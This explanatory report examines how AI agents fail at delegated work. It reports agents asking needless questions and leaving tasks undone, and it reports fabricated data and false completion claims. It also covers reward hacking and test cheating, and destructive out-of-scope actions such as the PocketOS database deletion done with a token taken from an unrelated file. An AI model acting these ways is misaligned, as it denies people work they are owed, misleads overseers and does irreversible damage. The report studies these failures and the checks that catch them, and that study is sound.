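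*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 104 questions whose answers were scattered across several databases. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, was right 57% of the time. GPT-5 sorted 196 wrong answers into classes the researchers had defined. In 57% of these, the agent had a sound plan and the right data but carried out the plan wrongly, for instance by using a search pattern for MALE that also matched FEMALE. In 31% the plan itself was wrong, and in 11% the agent used the wrong data.

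In AutoBuddy, Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each and counted 907 overlooked tasks and 1,663 false alarms, in which the agent listed work that the employee did not owe. In 60% of the false alarms, somebody had already answered the request, and in 28% the request was for a colleague. Agents fully completed about half of the tasks they found and attempted. When they fell short, it was most often because they stopped to ask a question or reported that they were blocked.

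Some of those questions were needless. In one case, a colleague asked by email for every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more to be sent, and by chat for every unsent invoice past its due date. An agent built on GPT-6 Luna could have done both, but it treated the requests as conflicting rules, asked which one applied, and sent nothing. In an office this might be forgivable, because the colleague could answer in a minute. The benchmark allowed only one attempt per task, so the agent failed both tasks.

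When several agents work together, the way they interact can also cause failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes, called MAST, drawn from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. According to an online summary of the paper's second version, 42% of failures were specification issues and 37% were misalignment between agents, such as one agent withholding information another needs. Most of the rest were failures to check the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a later version covers 1,642 runs, which a language model labelled.

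Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents in two public databases from the user's point of view. The system went beyond what the user had asked for in 261 incidents, and users could not tell where information had come from in 224. But 65% of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, including chatbots that would not count as agents here. Among the 242 incidents with more autonomous systems, exceeding the request was still the most common failure (91 incidents), followed by actions that took effect before anyone could stop them (54).

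| Source | Systems | Number coded | Leading classes | Coder agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | Many kinds of agent software, to mid-2025 | 1,196 episodes | External tool or API failure 26%; tool misuse 15% | 0.65 for type, 0.71 for responsibility (people, 150 episodes) |
| Li and colleagues, papers | Systems in published research, to mid-2025 | 397 records | Misinterpreted observations 9%; planning 8% | 0.72 for type (people, 80 records) |
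| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Seven multi-agent frameworks | Over 200 runs | Specification 42%; misalignment between agents 37% | 0.88 (people, 15 runs) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Coding agents with seven models, mostly from 2025 | 1,184 failed runs | Epistemic errors, meaning errors in what the agent took to be true | 0.78–0.94 (people, starting from an AI draft) |
| Ma and colleagues | Three data agents, 2026 | 196 wrong answers | Implementation 57%; plan 31% | 0.42–0.46 for the main classes (two AI judges) |
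| Chen and colleagues (AutoBuddy) | One office agent with 17 models, 2025–2026 | 907 misses, 1,663 false alarms, 2,483 failed attempts | Of failed attempts: stopped to ask or blocked 36%; wrong or incomplete content 30% | None: fixed rules assign the class |
| Wang and colleagues | Chatbots and agents in public use | 695 incidents | Exceeded the request 38%; unclear source of information 32% | 0.74–0.93 (people, 139 incidents) |

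Some of the agreement figures are stronger evidence than others. Zhao and colleagues' annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have made them agree more than if they had worked from scratch. The 0.88 for MAST is based on 15 runs. The blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* reports 0.77 agreement between MAST's automated judge and human labels.

### Why the rankings differ

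People report failures that they can see. Li and colleagues found cases on GitHub by searching for words such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which describe visible breakdowns. An agent that adds up the wrong column produces no error message, and its user may never open a discussion about it. Li and colleagues describe their result as a difference in what each source makes visible, not as a measure of how common each failure is.

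Benchmark studies have the opposite bias, because researchers often discard runs in which something outside the agent broke. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes failures caused purely by infrastructure. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs (24%) that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems. Excluding such runs makes sense for studying the agent's behaviour, but an office that delegates work has to deal with them too. A ranking without them will understate how often the office needs a fallback for a service that is down.

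Failures also vary by type of work, even within one benchmark. On AutoBuddy's business-system tasks, such as updating customer records, agents stopped to ask in 28.9% of attempts. On tasks involving documents and messages, their most distinctive problem was using the wrong record, audience or channel, at 20.7%. On research tasks, the most distinctive problem was wrong or incomplete content, at 27.8%.

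Which failures are common also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked half of AutoBuddy's tasks, and these misses made up 65% of the credit it lost. The five strongest models overlooked between three and nine of the 120 tasks and lost most of their credit while doing the work. GPT-6.1 Sol overlooked only about one task per run, fewer than any other model, but stopped to ask in 41% of its attempts, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An office that switched between these two models would need to check for different failures, even if the software around the model stayed the same.

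The share of each error type also depends on which model labels the failures. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat GPT-5's labeling, the share of implementation errors fell from 57% to 44%, and the share of wrong plans rose from 31% to 42%. The order stayed the same, as the researchers point out, but the gap shrank from 26 points to 2. One of the researchers also reviewed 30 runs and chose exactly the same label as GPT-5 on 20.

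Part of the trouble is that the definitions of a wrong plan and a wrong implementation overlap. Suppose one book has a single rating of 5 and another has 99 ratings of 4. The average of all the ratings is 4.01, but an agent that averages the two books' averages gets 4.5. Ma and colleagues give this kind of error as an example of a wrong plan. But the instructions to the judge give a wrong implementation as one where the agent calculates an overall average by dividing by the number of unique entities. A judge could reasonably choose either class. The finding that agents usually choose the right data is more reliable than the finding that implementation errors outnumber bad plans, because wrong data selection stayed at 11% to 13% under both judges.

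The codebook also limits what coders can find. Li and colleagues mapped their failure types onto MAST, which was designed for teams of agents, and 63% of their GitHub episodes belonged to types with no counterpart there. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own separate context. Class names can also mislead. MAST includes needless repetition of steps and loss of history under specification, so its 42% for that class covers more than failures due to unclear or misread instructions.

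### Which classes lead across sources

The best-supported pattern is that agents often choose a sensible course and then carry it out wrongly. Tool misuse is the most common type of agent error on GitHub. Faulty implementation was the most common class under both of Ma and colleagues' automated judges, though only narrowly under the second. In AutoBuddy, wrong content and wrong targets together account for half of the failed attempts. These sources cover different work and classify failures by different methods (human coders, automated judges and fixed rules), so the pattern is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one method.

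Agents also repeatedly miss part of a request or go beyond it. This class includes the missing email and wrong audiences in AutoBuddy, the unrequested actions in Wang and colleagues' incidents, and the ignored instructions that made several models lose comparisons in GDPval. The evidence for this class is weaker because each source defines it differently.

It is less clear how common planning errors are. They make up 31% to 42% of Ma and colleagues' wrong answers but under 1% of the GitHub episodes. The higher figure is probably the better guide for analytical work, because Ma and colleagues checked every answer against a known result and so caught the wrong answers that bad plans produced. A GitHub user would have had to notice that a plausible answer was wrong.

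External failures are the most common class only on GitHub, but most of the other studies either removed them or had no class for them. Benchmark results therefore don't show that these failures are rare at work. An office can measure them easily, since a tool that fails usually leaves an error in the log.

The classes still seem to cover newer failures. Li and colleagues applied their codebook, unchanged, to 69 failures from studies published between July 2025 and September 2026, and all but one fitted an existing type. Each type's share of failures may have changed, however, as the changes from model to model in AutoBuddy suggest.

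### From shares of failures to rates per task

Most of these figures are shares of failures. Suppose an older agent fails on 40 of 100 tasks, ten of them through tool misuse, and a newer one fails on ten of 100, five of them through tool misuse. Tool misuse has doubled as a share of failures, from 25% to 50%, but it causes half as many failures. Comparing only the shares would make the newer agent seem worse with tools.

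A rate per task requires the number of tasks attempted, including the successes. Li and colleagues' GitHub data can't provide this, because nobody recorded how many runs went well. AutoBuddy can, since every model faced the same 120 tasks. Pooling the 17 models and leaving out the cases that Chen and colleagues could not judge gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed in full | 42 |
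| Never noticed | 16 |
| Stopped to ask or reported being blocked | 15 |
| Right target, wrong or incomplete content | 13 |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 9 |
| Reported as done without the required change | 4 |
| Other | 2 |

The figures add up to 101 because of rounding. There were also about 27 false alarms for every 100 tasks. More than half of the failed attempts earned partial credit, so some of this work would still have been useful. The averages include several small, cheap models, so an office should use the figures for the model it intends to run.

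None of the counts in this section includes people doing the same work, so even AutoBuddy's rates don't show which errors are unusual for people. The closest human figure is from WebArena, where students failed about 11% of tasks because they misread the request or left something out. AutoBuddy's agents chose the wrong record, audience or channel at a similar rate, on 9% of tasks. But the students had explicit instructions for short tasks on websites, while the agents had to find their instructions in a mailbox, so the ratio between the two rates would be meaningless.

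An office can get a better comparison from its own work by giving the same 50 requests to an agent and to the staff who normally handle them. It can then remove anything that shows who did the work and have two people classify the errors in both sets using the same definitions. Fifty requests are too few to measure rare errors, but they would show whether staff also answer in the chat when the requester wanted an email.

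## Fabricated results and false claims of completion

In AutoBuddy's simulated office, agents reported about four of every 100 tasks as done without making the required change. A false report gives the manager no reason to check the work, whereas an agent that stops to ask a question at least lets the manager know that the work is unfinished.

Fabrication means inventing data, results or sources and presenting them as real. A false completion claim is a report that work was done or checked when it was not. Scorer-gaming means passing the check on the work without doing the task, for example by writing code that returns the one answer the test expects. It is often impossible to tell whether the agent "knew" better. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgement, which makes the report inaccurate but not dishonest. A delegator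 can check whether the record of the run supports the claim without deciding whether the agent was dishonest.

### What false reports contain

Most of the false reports that users have caught overstate what the agent's real work achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 339 claims from logged conversations between developers and coding agents, all of which the agent conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The agent overstated what its work achieved in 69% of them, misdescribed something in the record (such as a count or a check result) in 13%, gave an unsupported technical explanation in 12%, and credited real work to the wrong place or version in 8%.

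One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request was tracking. Another reported that a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check belonged to the previous version. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Each agent could truthfully have told a reviewer that its check had passed, but the check did not show that the work was complete.

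These proportions cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. The sample excludes invented figures that nobody doubted, so fabrication may be more common than the proportions suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a fabrication by an agent that had to count consecutive alerts that no person had responded to. The agent claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

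### What training and grading reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If the check only tests whether a spreadsheet has numbers in the right column, invented numbers score as well as real ones and take fewer steps. If invented numbers earn high scores often enough, the model will tend to invent plausible numbers whenever the real ones are hard to get.

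Anthropic found a fault of this kind while training Mythos 5.1. Some tasks opened on a login screen, but the instructions gave no password, so attempts that guessed one did better. Anthropic then tested its models on tasks without a history of that fault, and every model tried to guess or find credentials every time. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training tasks either rewarded cheating or left room for it. The habit and a reward for it therefore occurred together, but to show that the reward caused the habit, Anthropic would have to compare the model with one trained without the faulty tasks.

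Training can also reward false assurances. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicts how software will respond learned to add statements of success to its predictions. An AI judge scored these predictions higher, although they were no more accurate. Some judges are harder to fool, and in another test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers with no content won less than 1% of comparisons with a strong model's answers.

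Grading can also reward a guess over "I don't know". If an agent knows 70 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others, it scores 70 by admitting ignorance on the other 30 and averages 76 by guessing. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would lower the average for guessing to 52. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks don't deduct points for wrong answers, and so push developers towards models that guess. In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its o4-mini model ranks above a newer model on accuracy alone, despite giving far more wrong answers. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%, while the newer model was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

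The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of agents' fabrication it explains. Anthropic reports that, on questions answered without tools, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones, is about the same.

### When the agent lacks the information

The best experimental evidence concerns tools that fail without indicating the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure, and when it was, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold.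 None of the nine production prompts the researchers audited included instructions for handling a tool failure.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found evidence against a rival explanation, that agents repeatedly try a broken tool, fill their working memory with misleading results, and eventually make something up. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. They treated the damaged data as valid and built on it, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. When the tool plainly refused access, agents retried more and fabricated less often, doing so in 11% to 15% of runs. That rate is still high for a failure that nobody could mistake for data, so marking failures clearly may not always work as well as it did in the other experiment.

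Conflicting rules can also lead agents to fabricate. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, describes customer-facing agents that must stay in character, may not reveal certain data and may not send the customer elsewhere. If the system behind them fails, no honest answer satisfies every rule. Agents in this position made up explanations, such as error codes, and kept doing so once they had started.

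Summarizing long runs may also lead to false claims, though this has the weakest support of the proposed causes. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness may replace the early part of a long run with a summary. If the summary records that the tests passed and the agent then changes the code, its final report can repeat a result that was true of an earlier version. This would explain one case in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Twelve of Yang and colleagues' 339 claims also credited work to the wrong version. But an agent can lose track of versions even when no text has been lost, and neither source tested whether summaries caused these errors.

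### Rates for 2026 models

The published rates differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Yang and colleagues checked one report from each of 435 randomly sampled coding sessions against the record of the work. They counted any claim that the record contradicted or that went beyond the evidence in it, but a missing test alone did not count. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), agents worked on small repositories that offered both a proper fix and a shortcut that looked finished, and a program compared each agent's final message with its command log. The September system card uses a classifier that flags only clear contradictions between the model's actions and its report. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a test from Anthropic's June card, in which models had to describe a coding session that had ended with failing tests and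 missing features.

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Real reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% of 435 |
| *AgentSWE* | Runs in which an agent modified by another agent made a claim that its logs contradicted | 13 of 33 |
| *Low-Cost Assays* | Runs that claimed passing tests without running any, left out a destructive command, or said almost nothing about edits | Gemini CLI 5 of 18; Claude Code 2 of 18; most others none |
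| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Invented values or reasons after a tool failed | 10–25% |
| Digital Applied | Dishonest summaries of an unfinished session | Sonnet 4.6 65.2%; Mythos 5 6.0%; Fable 5 4.6%; Opus 4.8 3.7% |
| Anthropic, September card | Training episodes whose final report clearly contradicted the work | Opus 4.6 0.59%; Mythos 5.1 0.18% |
| Anthropic, September card | Use of a solution left in the files without telling the user | Mythos 5.1 70.1% |

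The 37% is about 200 times the 0.18%, but both can be right. Yang and colleagues count a report that passes a plugin based on a test against a stand-in, while a classifier built to flag only clear-cut cases would probably miss it. Each report also makes many claims, and their detection results imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful. The 37% is more useful to someone about to rely on a report, but it comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, mostly early adopters, and may not hold for company code or office work.

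Small tests can miss even fairly frequent false claims of completion. In *Low-Cost Assays*, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, but each had only 12 runs. Zero cases in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%.

Newer Claude models make fewer plainly false reports. The rate of contradictory reports fell by about two-thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 on the same training tasks, and dishonest summaries have fallen much more since Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic made these measurements on its own models. However, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the summaries. It was more inclined to present a real bug as a design decision, according to Digital Applied, and that is harder to catch than a false "all tests pass".

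Progress on scorer-gaming is less even. On a large group of coding tasks, Anthropic found that training rewarded Mythos 5.1 for getting answers from outside the task's materials in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, at 20% to 28% of episodes on a comparable set, though Anthropic notes that whether an attempt is wrong often depends on the context. On coding problems that a model cannot solve honestly, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.0%, according to *Section 4a*, a third-party copy of an Anthropic card. Mythos 5.1 silently used leaked solutions less often than Opus 5 but about as often as several older models, so there is no clear trend. METR's trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol shows that cheating also persisted outside Anthropic in mid-2026.

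### How this compares with people

People also fabricate results. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna et al., 2022), a Dutch survey, used a method that hides individual answers and estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years.

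These figures count people, whereas the figures for agents count runs or reports. If each researcher did 30 analyses in three years and the 4.3% who invented data did so once, the human rate would be 0.14% of analyses. If they did so every time, it would be 4.3%. The rate for agents after an unmarked tool failure is higher than either, at 10% to 25%. But the experimenters chose a situation that invites fabrication, and nobody has tested researchers in the same one. Agents probably fabricate more often than people do, but how much more often is unknown. Anthropic seems to agree that people do better here, since its card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives fabrication as an example of how the model falls short of human researchers.

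Survey interviewers are a closer parallel to agents, because some are paid for each completed interview and can earn as much by inventing one as by conducting it. Schräpler and Wagner (2005), in *Characteristics and impact of faked interviews in surveys*, studied fakes in a large German household survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, which makes invented answers easier to spot. Detected fakes accounted for at most a few per cent of the interviews in any of the survey's samples, but the true share could be higher because a good fake can escape detection.

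Most interviewers and researchers are honest, and a survey firm that finds a dishonest one can discard all of that person's work. An office cannot weed out dishonest copies of an agent this way, because every copy has much the same tendencies. A month of honest reports on legible receipts is also little evidence of how the agent will handle a blurred one.

Fear of being caught restrains people. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct were less likely to report having committed it. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. It may still reason about being checked, as Anthropic saw in most of Mythos 5.1's long coding episodes early in training, but there it risks only a lower score. Catching an agent's false report does not make the next one less likely unless somebody changes the prompt, the tools or the model.

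Agents often admit a false claim when a user challenges it, but the rate is unknown because Yang and colleagues selected their cases for having an admission. An admission may also mean little, because an agent that agrees with whatever the user says will also admit to errors it did not make. In *Low-Cost Assays*, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with a user's false claim about the code in all six tests, while Claude Code and three of the models never did. Asking for the log entry is more useful than asking "Did you really run the tests?"

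Admissions of failure that agents volunteer are more trustworthy than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE*, agents built or optimised other agents and then reported on their work. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, while all nine unsupported reports claimed completion.

### Whether reviewers notice

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

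Experienced reviewers catch more wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%. The radiologists could see the whole image, while a manager reading an agent's summary usually sees less of the evidence. There is little reason to expect managers to catch a larger share of errors, though figures from mammograms cannot simply be applied to tasks like checking invoices.

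Agents also create more work for each reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice the output. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The cause of the rise is partly uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, but the more cautious estimate is that AI raised the number by about 46%. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

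The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Over the same period, total volume grew from 100 pull requests to about 310 for every 100 at the start, and the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed near 50%.

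The company did not reverse merged changes more often, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they did not measure what share of errors reviewers caught, and a team only reverses a change when somebody notices a problem. An overstated claim about a rarely used feature could go unnoticed for a long time. Scrutiny is also lacking in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review.

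### Checks that work

The easiest fix, made before the review, is to have tools label failed or incomplete results as failures and to add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying what to write when data is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the added sentence also produced a standard marker that a text search can find. Telling a model not to cheat is less effective. On the unsolvable coding problems, such an instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Opus 4.6's only from 45.0% to 37.5%.

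Rerunning the work catches claims about tests that never ran, if the reviewer reruns the delivered version. In *AgentSWE*, four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents were assurances about code whose final version had never been run. The rerun also has to match real use, because the plugin test would have passed again if it had been repeated against the same stand-in.

Tests that the agent can neither see nor edit are harder to game. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) used hidden tests to confirm 13 cases in which coding agents had claimed more than they delivered. In one, the agent reported that its single test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests. The researchers also checked whether agents had tampered with existing tests. They found no added markers to skip a test, and no case where the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. Most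 of the false claims that hidden tests catch may therefore come from agents writing weak tests, and a reviewer can't tell that a test is weak just by seeing that it passed.

A second AI system can compare the report with the log, but it works better with specific instructions. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when they told it to go through each claim and check the reported observations, the version concerned, how much was completed and any explanation. Human reviewers can make the same checks. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, so the true catch rate could be lower.

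A reviewer has to check figures against the source documents. If an agent has invented eight of the 200 amounts it reported from receipts, checking 20 at random gives a 58% chance of finding at least one. Checking the 20 receipts that are hardest to read gives a much better chance, because those are where an agent is most likely to have invented an amount.

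## Actions nobody asked for

An out-of-scope action is one that nobody asked or permitted the agent to take. A manager can catch an invented figure in a report before anybody relies on it, but checking helps less once the agent has deleted files, bought goods or sent a form. Most out-of-scope actions are small. ChannelNews' *Curtail : "Les agents de programmation basés sur l'IA endommagent du code* summarises more than 2,000 trials with 88 models, in which an agent that fixed a bug also changed about four things it had no instruction to touch. Curtail sells software for testing code, so it has an interest in that result, and the count doesn't show how many of the changes did harm. Destructive actions seem to be much rarer but can do far more harm.

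### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

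To do so, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent deleted the volume with one command. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so both disappeared within nine seconds.

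The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Railway had recovered the three months of data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Some accounts end before the recovery, including Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, which treats the data as permanently lost. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, explains that the deletion had made backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps off-site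 backups for disasters.

Other customers can't count on the same help. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 asked Railway to restore a live database that someone had deleted by mistake, and received an automated reply that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

### The instructions and the "confession"

Accounts differ on what the agent was told to do. Crane says it acted entirely on its own initiative, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told it to delete a database. However, Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". The article bases its account on Crane, but his post mentions no such command. If there was one, the agent's error was choosing the wrong thing to clean up, a mistake it is easier to imagine a person making.

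Crane's account is more direct evidence, though he was blaming two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. The full record of the run would settle the matter, but neither his post nor Abdelwahab's includes it.

The rule the agent later quoted from its standing instructions also doesn't explicitly cover deleting a cloud volume. It forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. The agent still violated the rule's intent, since wiping a volume is worse than anything the rule lists, and a sensible engineer would have applied it.

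The quotation comes from what Crane calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. A language model produces such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation. That conversation presumably contained the rules, the commands and a question that implied fault, so the model could have produced a convincing confession whatever had led to the deletion.

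Someone with the record could check parts of the answer, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But only something the agent wrote before the deletion could support the claim that it guessed. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic has likewise warned, in discussing other incidents, that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives.

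### What made one wrong step so costly

The agent chose the deletion, but several other conditions turned it into a weekend without bookings.

| Contribution | Source | If it had been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to fix a login problem by deleting storage, without asking | Agent | No deletion |
| Using a token created for other work | Agent | No access to the volume by that route |
| A token with far more power than its purpose required | PocketOS and Railway | Railway would have refused the command |
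| Immediate deletion, with no confirmation and no undo | Railway | PocketOS could have reversed it |
| Backups deleted along with the volume | Railway, and PocketOS's reliance on them | PocketOS could have restored a recent copy itself |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had spent years asking for narrower ones. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that setup did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. On either account, PocketOS had left a very powerful token where the agent could read it.

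Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, which had no such delay. A company used to human slips would naturally put the safeguard on the website, because that is where people normally delete volumes. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

The agent, the token and the missing undo were each necessary for the loss, so dividing the blame into percentages would be meaningless. For a delegator, the agent's tendency to attempt such repairs affects how often incidents like this happen, while the token, the missing undo and the backups determined how severe this one was. The same wrong step today would probably mean only an hour of alarm for a Railway customer.

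Companies tend to blame such incidents on the access they had granted. Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes* notes that after Amazon's Kiro agent took down one of the company's services in one region in December 2025, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and began requiring peer review for access to live systems. That explanation can be true without explaining why the agent took the step.

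### Other deletions, and one purchase

Several later cases look more like accidents. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The folder of old copies contained 614 links to the live folders. When the agent cleared out that folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. TechRadar's *I broke something* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the account rests on one person's word.

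In a February case reported in The Indian Express's *I nearly had a heart attack*, the investor Nick Davidov says Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary files, received it, and then accidentally deleted 15 years of family photos while renaming folders. Apple's cloud service still had copies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent that William Baude had asked to update page numbers deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox.

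In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data.

The most widely reported case of October 2026 may not have involved an agent. Anonymous sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had erased the edited season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed a "human factor" and "not AI", and said the main problem was that the production company's backup had failed. The company's chief executive declined to comment, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Without a published log, the case is weak evidence about agents.

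Two cases from 2025 resemble PocketOS more closely. In July, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database even though he had forbidden any changes during a freeze. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion. Earlier, in February, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking.

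### Would a person have done it?

Engineers delete live databases too. Late on the evening of 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a backup database server. He meant to clear the data on that server but ran the command on the main one. According to GitLab's public postmortem, he noticed within a second or two, but most of the data was already gone. The regular backups had not been working, so GitLab restored a copy about six hours old and lost the changes made since then.

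The GitLab engineer made a slip. He was authorized to clear the backup server, and his plan was reasonable, but he typed the command in the wrong window. It also helps to sort the agents' cases by whether the action would have been acceptable if it had hit the intended target.

| Case | Acceptable on the intended target? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 (a person) | Yes, he was clearing a server under repair | Company's own account |
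| Developer's files, September 2026 | Yes, the agent was clearing old copies | One deleted post |
| Family photos, February 2026 | Probably, the task was to tidy the desktop | Owner's account |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No, nobody had asked it to delete even test storage | Owner and cloud provider |
| Replit, July 2025 | No, the user had forbidden changes | Owner, with the company's acknowledgement |
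| Operator, February 2025 | No, the user had asked only for a search | Journalist's account |

The cases marked "yes" or "probably" are wrong-target errors. People make these errors often enough that software designers added the recycle bin, and there is no good evidence that agents make them ten times as often. Agents may do more damage per error, because a program can delete 48,000 files before anyone notices.

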